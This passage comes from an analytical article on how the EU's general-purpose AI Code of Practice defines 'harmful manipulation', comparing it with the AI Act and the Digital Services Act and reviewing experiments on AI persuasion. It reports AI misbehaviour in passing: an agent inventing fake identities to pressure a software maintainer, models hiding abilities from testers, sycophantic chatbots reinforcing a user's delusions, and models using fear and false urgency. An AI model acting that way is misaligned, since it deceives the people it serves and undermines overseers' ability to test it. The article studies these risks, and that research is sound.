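They also wrote that some of the risks they had considered were serious but "better addressed" through the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the Digital Markets Act. This is a good argument in the case of hiring software, since an employer's system may discriminate because of how its maker built it, whichever model it runs on.

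Harmful manipulation stayed on the list even though other EU laws also address it. The civil-society signatories replied that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks regardless of the duties of companies further down the chain. The Digital Omnibus has also weakened the argument that other rules already cover these risks, because it postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

Another reason is known mainly through the chairs' opponents. According to the civil-society letter, the chairs explained on their website that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories answered that all but one of the company frameworks cited there failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. If the chairs did use the existing frameworks as their template, they would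 have copied the gaps too.

The December draft suggests that existing practice influenced the list. The chairs' criteria for selecting risks included whether providers could assess a risk at the level of the model, and whether providers or scientists had already shown how to test aspects of it. The chairs deleted these criteria in March, on the ground that they might change and depend on the signatory. A match between a company's tests and the Code's list may therefore partly reflect companies' influence on the Code.

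Article 56 of the Act also requires the drafting of codes to take "international approaches" into account, which is why the final text refers to them. In December the chairs named the documents they had in mind: the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and papers by a United Nations advisory body and the OECD.

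This requirement explains why the list includes CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but not why it omits discrimination, since Recital 110 includes bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches had identified. The civil-society signatories made the same point using the later edition of the scientific report, which describes biased outputs, privacy violations and non-consensual intimate images as "already well established" harms.

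The chairs also said they left the remaining risks open to avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set" while so much was uncertain. That aim is sensible, but requiring providers to search for other risks serves it better than inviting them to consider some. The July text moved in that direction by requiring providers to draw on the examples. The chairs added a capability that "could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of risk, without saying who had persuaded them. The critics had asked for these risks to be mandatory but got a stronger procedure instead.

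The AI Office doubted whether a voluntary code was the right place for such a list. In a box in the December draft, it noted that systemic risk must have the same meaning for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. It suggested that some of the criteria and lists "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines, but they stayed in the Code.

### How legal scholars read the result

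Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose paper *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes the list as a compromise, add that its four entries are "largely, though not exclusively" traditional AI safety concerns. They trace the problem to the Act as much as to the Code, and in particular to the word "specific". They see three ways to read it:

- The type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
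- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
- The risk must come from capabilities that advanced models have, even if other models share them. Discrimination and false information would then qualify easily.

They would prefer an open formulation like the last, but conclude that the law supports the reading based on the level of risk. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities, and the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as going beyond ordinary text or image generation. That reading doesn't exclude discrimination in principle, but a provider would have to test whether its new model makes large-scale discrimination substantially worse than existing models do. The commentary *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* also calls the definition vague. It distinguishes two interpretations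 and sees difficulties in both, over where a risk originates and how far it affects the internal market.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh also offer a taxonomy of their own. They start from research on financial crises, where a risk is systemic if it can bring down a whole system and not just one institution. From this and other fields they take four criteria: the scale of the damage, harm to a collective beyond the sum of individual harms, irreversibility, and complex connections that let failures spread. They then sort risks by where the failure arises:

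- **A single model that everyone uses.** Its biased outputs could appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
- **Several models that fail together**, for example because companies trained them on similar data.
- **A model built into a large platform.** Their example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, producing sexualised images of people without their consent at scale on X.
- **A model built into an institution**, such as predictive policing that repeats past bias in deciding where officers go.

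Compared with this taxonomy, the Code's list looks narrow because each specified risk starts from what one model can do or enable. The Code lists interactions between AI systems as a possible source of risk, but no mandatory entry covers many models failing in the same way or an institution depending on one of them.

The wider taxonomy also includes large-scale discrimination and false information, whether or not the model is among the most advanced. But the taxonomy would be hard to turn into duties for a single provider, because a provider can test its own model but can't see how its competitors' models will fail. The three scholars accept that a legislator may limit duties to certain models for practical reasons, but they object to the Act making that limit part of the definition of systemic risk.

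### Which entries are European

The code's list of risks comes mostly from the international discussion of AI safety, not from the EU's own view of what is dangerous. CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control come from that discussion, according to Recital 110, and none of the four documents that the chairs named in December is an EU text. Automated AI research comes from the same discussion, and its nearest counterpart in the Act is the recital's phrase about models "training other models".

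The EU already had a model of systemic risk in the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess four groups of risks: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to civic debate, elections and public security, and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and minors. If the drafters had simply extended that approach to AI models, discrimination would have had a secure place on the list and weapons would hardly have come first. Of the Code's four entries, only harmful manipulation overlaps much with the earlier law. EU law did shape the five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1 and, with them, the open-ended search.

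Manipulation has roots in both AI safety research, which measures persuasion as a model capability, and EU law, which has long been concerned with elections and fundamental rights. The March draft came closest to a purely European definition. Under that draft, the risk existed if providers couldn't rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that their model would enable the manipulative techniques described in the Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices. The chairs removed that test from the final text, so the definition in Appendix 1.4 no longer refers to the ban.

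## What counts as harmful manipulation

Because the final text no longer refers to the ban, providers have to work out what harmful manipulation covers from the Code's own wording. The short entry in Appendix 1.4 describes strategic distortion that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The risk includes a marked improvement in a model's ability to use these methods, especially over several turns of conversation and where people don't know about the influence or couldn't reasonably notice it. According to the entry, such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

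The glossary of Samwald and colleagues defines "including" and its grammatical variants to mean that the items listed are a minimum and there may be others. A provider that tests only long conversations, or only influence that people can't detect, may therefore not have covered the whole risk. The glossary also defines deception, but not persuasion, distortion, targeting or high-stakes decision-makers.

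### The definition, element by element

The entry begins with "enabling", as the CBRN and cyber entries do, but unlike them it doesn't mention malicious actors. The manipulator could therefore be a foreign government, a political party, an advertiser or the provider itself. It is less clear whether the entry covers a model that manipulates people on its own initiative, since such a model isn't enabling anyone else. Appendix 1.3 lists a tendency to manipulate or deceive among the possible sources of risk, and under the recitals, the chapter should be interpreted in line with its purpose, so a cautious provider would treat this kind of manipulation as covered.

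"Strategic" implies that somebody has an aim. If a chatbot gave millions of voters the wrong polling date because it had confused two elections, the damage might equal that of a planned campaign, but nobody would have planned it. The provider would therefore have to consider the failure through open-ended identification, where false content is one of the examples. Cases between accident and intent are harder to classify. For example, a model trained to keep people talking may learn to flatter and mislead them, although nobody at the company intended that.

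"Distortion" suggests that the influence makes beliefs or choices worse, not just different. Few people would say a voter's belief was distorted if she changed her mind after reading an accurate summary of a party's tax plans. But there is no agreed standard for an undistorted political opinion, so while an experiment can show that opinions changed, whether they were distorted is a matter of judgement.

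The definition covers effects on either beliefs or behaviour. A campaign that convinces people that an election was rigged falls within it even if they vote as before. A campaign that leaves people confused, or distrustful of all news, fits less well because it need not produce any particular belief. The November 2024 draft explicitly covered loss of trust in the media, but the final entry leaves this open to interpretation.

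The entry gives no number for a "large population". For "high-stakes decision-makers" the number doesn't matter, because deceiving a single finance minister could be enough. Many ordinary victims belong to neither group. If a criminal uses a model to defraud forty pensioners, the victims are hardly a large population and don't take high-stakes decisions in the usual sense. If the same method works on forty thousand pensioners, the case for including it is strong, though the drafters removed the explicit reference to fraud in July 2025.

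Some of the three methods are much more objectionable than others. Samwald and colleagues define deception as model behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. This definition does not require intent, and it covers a model that hides its abilities from testers. Charities, advertisers and election campaigns routinely use persuasion and personalised targeting. These become harmful manipulation only in combination with the other elements, so "strategic distortion" has to separate lawful campaigning from the systemic risk. The list does not include threats. It also leaves out the way choices are presented, such as an assistant always putting one company's product at the top, unless a provider treats this as a form of persuasion.

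The emphasis on multi-turn interaction and undetected influence fits chatbots better than posters or leaflets. Because these are points of emphasis and not requirements, a flood of one-off messages also counts. Some undetected influence has become unlawful for other reasons. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, chatbots covered by the Act's transparency rules have had to make clear since 2 August 2026 that users are dealing with AI. But a person may know she is talking to a machine without knowing that a political party has instructed it to change her mind.

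### Manipulation and legitimate persuasion

Scholars have two main ways of separating manipulation from acceptable persuasion. They look either at the process, meaning how the influence works on a person's reasoning, or at the outcome, meaning whether the person ends up worse off. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company has signed the Code, so they have an interest in how regulators measure the risk.

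They treat persuasion as any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as a harmful subset of it. Rational persuasion uses facts, sound reasons and transparent goals, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. They count deception as a form of manipulation, but not coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, or nudging, which changes how a choice is presented.

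Manipulation in this sense always causes what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for herself. It causes outcome harm only if it works and the resulting change is against the person's interests. Either harm can occur without the other. A chatbot that invents a deadline to frighten someone into buying a sensible insurance policy causes process harm but perhaps no outcome harm. A user may also lose money on a risky investment after a chatbot gave him honest arguments for it, without having been manipulated.

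There are good reasons to start from the process. A developer can observe how often a model uses manipulative techniques before release, whereas most of the harm would appear only afterwards, and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to participants to measure it. In elections, an outcome test would also require somebody to decide which votes are against a voter's interests, and regulators should not want to make that judgment. But a pure process test misses influence that is one-sided overall even though each sentence is honest. If one well-funded party can hold a patient, accurate, one-sided conversation with every voter, it could tilt an election without deceiving anybody.

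Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and others in which the amount of factual detail in a model's answers was a main source of its persuasive power. If that holds outside experiments, the most effective political chatbots may largely pass a process test.

Akbulut and colleagues place the Code, together with the AI Act, among frameworks that define harmful manipulation "primarily via harmful outcomes". They support this with Article 5 of the Act, which applies only where significant harm is at least likely. This describes the harm threshold fairly, but Article 5 also requires a manipulative technique, so it depends on process too. The Code's entry is more mixed. Distorted beliefs and damaged democratic processes are outcomes, while deception and influence that people can't detect concern the process. The other two methods, persuasion and personalised targeting, don't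 in themselves imply a harmful outcome or a manipulative process.

The Code probably leads providers to measure outcomes. Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers based on what a model can do, and the most natural measure of a model's ability to persuade is how much it changes what people think or do. A provider that measures only this will count honest and dishonest persuasion together. For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative techniques separately.

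### The ban in Article 5 and the Digital Services Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans manipulative AI systems only under demanding conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban therefore does not cover a false belief that leads to no decision, even if many people hold it.

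The ban applies to public bodies as well as companies. Carette (2026), a lawyer at the Belgian firm Simont Braun, notes in *Boundaries Of AI* that it applies however long a system has been in use. According to Carette's summary of the Commission's non-binding guidelines on the banned practices, ordinary commercial practices such as advertising aren't treated as manipulative in themselves. Banks may also consider a customer's age or finances when assessing a loan, provided they follow the relevant laws.

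Some of the clearest examples in the guidelines come from the related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. They include a game that uses AI to hook children with personalised rewards, scams aimed at older people, and advertisements for predatory loans that target poor districts. Carette reads the ban as requiring intentional targeting, so a system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data doesn't automatically fall under it.

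Which authority enforces the rules depends on who built the system. The Brussels Times reports that the AI Office handles systems from the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities are responsible for most of the rest. If a model developer's own chatbot manipulates people, the case goes to the AI Office, but a consultancy that builds a manipulative tool on that developer's model will normally answer to a national authority.

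Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They have this duty even if nobody has manipulated anyone. They must consider how the design of their services contributes to these risks and how outsiders might abuse the services, for example with fake or automated accounts.

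| | The Code, Appendix 1.4(4) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | DSA, Article 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Signatories with models that carry systemic risk | Those who sell or use the AI system | Platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU |
| What triggers it | Having such a model, even a weak persuader | A manipulative technique that distorts a decision and makes significant harm at least likely | The size of the service |
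| Who has to be at risk | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | One person is enough | Civic discourse and elections generally |
| Are changed beliefs enough? | Yes | No | Yes, if they harm civic discourse |
| What follows | Assess the risk and reduce it if unacceptable | Stop | Assess the risk and reduce it |

The DSA's broad approach has the advantage of catching harm that comes from platform design. The second annual report on systemic risks under the DSA links features such as recommender systems to "addiction-like behaviour" among young users, according to The Brussels Times' *EU report warns online platform design is driving harms for children*. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* considers the DSA better than the AI Act at identifying systemic risk, but also reports the criticism that the DSA has no core definition of the term and leaves much to negotiation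 between regulators and platforms. Its literature review also mentions the worry that overlapping laws will lead to conflicting or duplicate risk assessments.

Model developers' and platforms' assessments of manipulation overlap less than it seems. A developer usually can't see how a platform ranks posts, and a platform usually can't test the model that wrote them. If each assessed its own part properly, the two assessments would complement each other. A greater danger than duplication is that each relies on the other to assess the risk.

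### Three cases

A mass political chatbot campaign that hides its sponsor and lies to voters easily meets the Code's definition of harmful manipulation. A harder case is a party's chatbot that names its sponsor, sticks to accurate facts and adapts its arguments to each of five million voters. This campaign targets a large population, has a strategic aim and uses methods the Code lists, so whether it meets the definition depends on whether accurate but selective argument distorts beliefs. If distortion is judged by the process of persuasion, such argument probably doesn't. A provider still has to assess the risk, because the Code concerns what the model enables, and a model that can run this honest campaign can usually run a dishonest one as well.

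Article 5 would rarely apply to either version. Even if the chatbot lies, a prosecutor would have to show that voting differently significantly harmed someone or was likely to. The DSA applies if the campaign runs on a very large platform, for instance through automated accounts that reply to voters' posts. If the party uses its own website or app, the DSA's duty on elections doesn't apply, and the model developer's duty under the Code may be the only one of these three rules that does.

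**A chatbot that reinforces one user's delusions.** A man comes to believe that he has received a secret mission, and over several weeks a chatbot agrees with him and embellishes the story. His beliefs are distorted, the conversation has many turns, and he can't detect the influence. It may count as deception under the glossary if the model does this systematically. But the chatbot has no evident strategy, and it influences a single user rather than a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker.

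A provider could reasonably conclude that the case is outside the definition. The best counterargument is that a model that agrees too readily with one vulnerable person probably does so with thousands of others, and Akbulut and colleagues observe that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. This would meet the definition's requirement of a large population, but not its requirement of a strategy. The case therefore fits more naturally under open-ended identification, as a risk to public mental health.

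Article 5 is better suited to cases with a single victim. It can apply when a system has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not the aim, and the harm could well be significant. The obstacle is the word "purposefully", since a company will reply that it never set out to deceive anyone. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is no easier to use if the targeting must be intentional. The Commission has said it needs more evidence on self-help and emotional-support chatbots before deciding whether the Act's lists should change.

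In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, reported on an agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. An agent is a model that can act by itself, for example by sending messages or running code, and a maintainer decides which changes go into a piece of software. Almost everything about the conduct fits the Code's definition, since the agent followed a plan, used a deception that the maintainer would struggle to detect, and tried to change what the maintainer does.

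A software maintainer may not be the kind of target the entry covers. One maintainer isn't a large population, and most people would take high-stakes decision-makers to be ministers, judges or chief executives. However, the entry refers to high stakes and doesn't require high office, and if banks and hospitals run the software, approving a malicious change could do more damage than many ministerial decisions. This favours including the maintainer, at least where the software is widely used. But including everyone who approves code would leave the term with no real limit.

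The word "enabling" causes a further difficulty. If a criminal told the agent to pressure the maintainer, the model enabled manipulation, and possibly a cyberattack too. If the agent chose the tactic itself to finish an ordinary task, the case looks more like loss of control, whose entry mentions deception and misalignment with human intent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code's sources of risk already include several that apply to agents, including adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems. The provider must assess the behaviour under one heading or another, but the choice of heading affects how it tests the model. An experiment on how chatbots change voters' minds will not reveal whether an agent invents colleagues to get its work approved, and a team that studies loss of control may not record how the agent's targets react.

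### The taskforce meeting of March 2026

In 2026, signatories were still discussing how to categorise harmful manipulation. At a meeting of their taskforce on 27 March, Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models, proposed sorting manipulation scenarios by how people are exposed to the model: through a chatbot, a third-party application, an agent or disseminated content.

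This division by context is separate from the one in Appendix 1.4, which distinguishes targets and methods. The context largely determines who can observe the manipulation. A developer can study conversations with its own chatbot, subject to privacy rules, but it sees less of what happens inside another company's application. An agent may contact people who never chose to use AI. Disseminated content, such as a fake article or video, reaches people after somebody else has copied and posted it, so the developer may have no record of who saw it. The example of the delusional user belongs to the chatbot context and that of the software maintainer to the agent context, while a political campaign could use all four contexts.

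The proposal would be useful for writing risk scenarios, because Measure 2.2 requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. A provider that examined only its own chatbot would have an obvious gap in its scenarios. But exposure context does little to show whether influence is illegitimate, so the proposal would not settle the boundary between persuasion and manipulation.

The meeting took place more than eight months after the Code came out and about four months before the Commission could impose fines. A basic way of sorting scenarios was still one laboratory's proposal, not a taskforce decision, which suggests that signatories had no common list of what to test. They may still have agreed on the core of the definition, and companies may have had workable scenarios of their own that they hadn't shared.

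At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office presented how the analysis of real-world use can support monitoring after release and complement tests before it, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such analysis would help most with chatbots and least with content that has left the developer's systems. The meeting also covered whether a company may press ahead because competitors are releasing unsafe models. The AI Office wants to allow this only in exceptional circumstances. CADE's account mentions no decision on manipulation.

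The European Commission's report on Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for systemic risk within a company, is an example of fuller guidance. It contains a legal analysis of the wording, comparisons with other safety-critical industries and a detailed checklist. The Commission does not seem to have published an equivalent for harmful manipulation, where providers would have more use for one.

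*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of how well existing benchmarks serve the Code, points out that the Code does not map its four specified risks onto particular capabilities and propensities. A team of experts from outside the companies worked out a mapping for the study by discussion, and described harmful manipulation as large-scale deception, political interference and "social destabilization". Appendix 1.4 does not use that last term, and the team's description does not explicitly include high-stakes decision-makers.

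*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) stays closer to the Code's wording. Its team assembled 19 public benchmarks for the four risks. Because the legal categories are broad and most benchmarks measure something narrow, they linked each benchmark to specific harms and then linked the harms to the risks. They then kept the benchmarks they judged to give the clearest evidence. Under either method, a model's result for "harmful manipulation" depends partly on what the researchers decided the term should include.

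## How manipulation by AI models is measured

Tests of AI manipulation measure either a model's ability, meaning how much it can change what people believe or do, or its propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative methods. Researchers have mostly studied ability, and mostly through persuasion, because it is much easier to measure whether an opinion has changed than whether it has been distorted. Neither kind of test measures harm directly. For example, persuading people to support a new housing policy doesn't harm them.

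### Experiments with conversations

Most of the evidence on ability comes from randomised experiments. A participant rates her agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns her to chat with a model instructed to persuade her or to a control group, which often chats with a model about something neutral. Afterwards she rates the statement again. If the first group averages 60 and the control group 50, the effect is 10 percentage points, which is the difference in average ratings and not the share of people who changed sides.

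Earlier work used written messages. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, showed that these could shift attitudes even on divisive subjects such as an assault weapons ban. Conversations seem to work better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 41 per cent further than a 200-word message written by the same model. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States.

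The average conversation in the UK experiments lasted nine minutes and shifted opinion by 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. When they contacted participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Opinions about candidates in a real election may be harder to move than opinions about policies that people rarely think about. A team that included Gabriela Czarnek and David Rand tested this before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, using models that argued for one of the two main candidates. The samples were more than 2,300 people in the US (Science in Poland), and more than 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland (Polskie Radio). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*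 (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a model that favoured her. The effect in Canada was almost three times as large.

These are points on a preference scale. A 3.9-point shift could mean that a few people switched candidates, or that many people warmed slightly to Harris but still voted for Trump. Nature Asia notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The targets of a covert campaign would not know this.

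A model's effect on people's attitudes is also a poor guide to its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as signatories only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and clicked to sign. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was close to zero in both experiments.

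The correlations are based on only 15 and 8 experimental conditions, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. The result still makes sense, because attitudes moved mainly among people who did not support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A provider that measured only beliefs would therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise people who already agree.

### Comparison with human persuaders

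It is hard to say whether 10 points is a lot without knowing what a skilled person could do in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with four groups of human persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

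| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by 1 point, which could be chance, and the models stayed about 4 points ahead.

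When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the models produced nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to type about 54.

In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus, while the AI increased them by 21.3 per cent. The money was real, but the amounts were small, and persuading someone to help a children's charity is an odd stand-in for harmful manipulation.

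The researchers went back to the participants in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up (committed to a plan for it in advance), but 2,782 people took part in the policy survey, enough to make it credible that most of the effect fades and a little of it lasts for months.

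The result applies to typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers normally work face to face, and the experiments did not test persuasion by a friend, a doctor or a trusted local politician. The comparison also leaves out most of what campaigns do. A useful alternative is *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate and with real campaign advertisements, using 5,198 participants.

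### What makes a model persuasive

Public concern has centred on personalisation, where a model looks for the argument that will work on a particular voter. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models participants' initial attitudes and, in some versions, demographic details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

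Akbulut and colleagues, however, point to an earlier study in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile worked significantly better, and they suggest that researchers may mean different things by personalisation. None of the experiments described here tested an assistant that had read someone's private messages for a year, which would know far more about that person than these models did.

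Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Across all the models, ten times as much training computation was associated with an extra 1.59 points. Among models whose training large companies had completed using their own methods, however, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness.

Post-training matters more. In this stage, developers shape how a model responds after it has learned from large amounts of text. Hackenburg and colleagues treat two versions of GPT-4o as equal in size, yet post-training made them differ in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. They also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had a chatbot send that reply each time. This raised a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.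 The method added much less to the leading commercial models.

These findings give a reason to doubt that the lightweight benchmarks behind the Code's "similarly safe or safer" exemption would detect a more persuasive model. They also weaken the assumption that the danger comes mainly from the most advanced models. If a small model can match a commercial one after cheap extra training, a propagandist doesn't need a model from a company that signed the Code.

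The amount of information had the largest effect on opinions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions 2.29 points more than just telling it to be persuasive, and worked better than techniques such as storytelling and appeals to moral values. In Canada, the effect fell by more than half when researchers took away the chatbot's access to facts, according to Polskie Radio. In the comparison with human persuaders, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed down.

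Models that make more claims tend to make more false ones. About 81 per cent of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was only 62 per cent when it was told to use facts, against 78 per cent with other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

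In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. A campaign therefore has little to gain from lying, but also little reason to check that its claims are accurate. Facts help only in changing opinions. In the petition experiments, the fact-based approach produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tried, 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

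### How often models use manipulative methods

Google DeepMind's study is the main one to measure propensity and ability together. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment and health. One group talked to a model instructed to use specific manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. A second group talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was instructed not to deceive or invent anything. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

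The researchers then had another AI model search the public policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They had first checked its ratings against human ones. Manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model with instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model without them. The second figure is more troubling because it suggests that a goal alone can be enough to produce some manipulation.

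Yet the extra manipulation brought little extra success. On public policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, and the two versions didn't differ significantly. The manipulative version did better on some measures in finance and health, but not on most. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of belief, and attacks on other groups with more. These correlations don't prove that fear backfires, because the model may have appealed to guilt more when people resisted. But the results do show that a provider can't measure a model's ability to manipulate by counting its manipulative phrases.

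Researchers can study propensity more cheaply with simulated users. *CogManip* (2026), for example, tested 13 models by having each one talk to a model playing the human, while a third model judged the conversations for manipulation. This method is quick and easy to repeat, and it allows tests that would be unethical with people, such as conversations with someone in a mental health crisis.

However, a simulated user can't have its mind changed the way a real person can. *CogManip* used versions of GPT-4o as both the human and the judge, so any blind spot in that model could affect the result twice. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques in the artificial conversations they generated than in their real ones, probably because simulated people behave differently from real people. A company that relied on simulation could therefore overestimate or underestimate the problem.

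Other tests check whether a model will refuse. PersuSafety, which Akbulut and colleagues describe, tests whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks and whether outside pressure changes their answer. Refusal tests are useful, but they only cover requests that look bad. Few models would refuse to give voters plenty of facts that all favour one side, which is roughly the most effective way to change opinions.

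### Monitoring real use

A developer can also monitor how people use its models after release. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. They also note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Unlike laboratory experiments, monitoring could show how many of these conversations involve persuasion, who starts them and whether a group of accounts is pushing the same message.

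Chat logs can't easily show how a model affects people. They don't record what a person believed beforehand or how she later voted, and people who discuss a candidate with a chatbot probably differ from those who don't. A developer could solve this by secretly giving random users a more persuasive version of its model, but that would be an experiment on voters without their consent, and arguably the kind of manipulation the Code is meant to prevent.

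### From a conversation to an election

Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and a campaign gets one million of them to talk to a persuasive model. If 3 per cent of those people (30,000) change their minds about how to vote, and 40 per cent of those changes last until election day, 12,000 votes change, or 0.12 per cent of the electorate. If all 12,000 move from one of the two leading candidates to the other, the gap between them changes by 24,000.

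The 40 per cent is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured after a month. The 3 per cent is an assumption, since none of the experiments observed actual votes. The result depends heavily on what else one assumes:

| Assumption | Voters reached | Change their vote | Changes that last | Votes changed | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 3% | 40% | 12,000 | 0.12% |
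| Model twice as persuasive | 10% | 6% | 40% | 24,000 | 0.24% |
| Conversations up to ten months before the vote | 10% | 3% | 14% | 4,200 | 0.042% |
| Conversations on the last day | 10% | 3% | 100% | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Few people willing to talk | 1% | 3% | 40% | 1,200 | 0.012% |
| Model built into a very popular app | 50% | 3% | 40% | 60,000 | 0.6% |
| Few willing, weak effect, long before the vote | 1% | 1% | 14% | 140 | 0.0014% |

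Sceptics think the lower rows are more realistic because researchers paid people to take part in these conversations, whereas most voters would close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this argument. They observe that the number of people who see political content usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, and that limited attention has always made it hard to change many minds for long. The conversations also left out the influence of rival campaigns, news and friends. If the other party runs an equally good chatbot, their effects may largely cancel out.

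People may also learn to discount what a chatbot tells them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at correcting economic misconceptions among people who thought it was politically biased.

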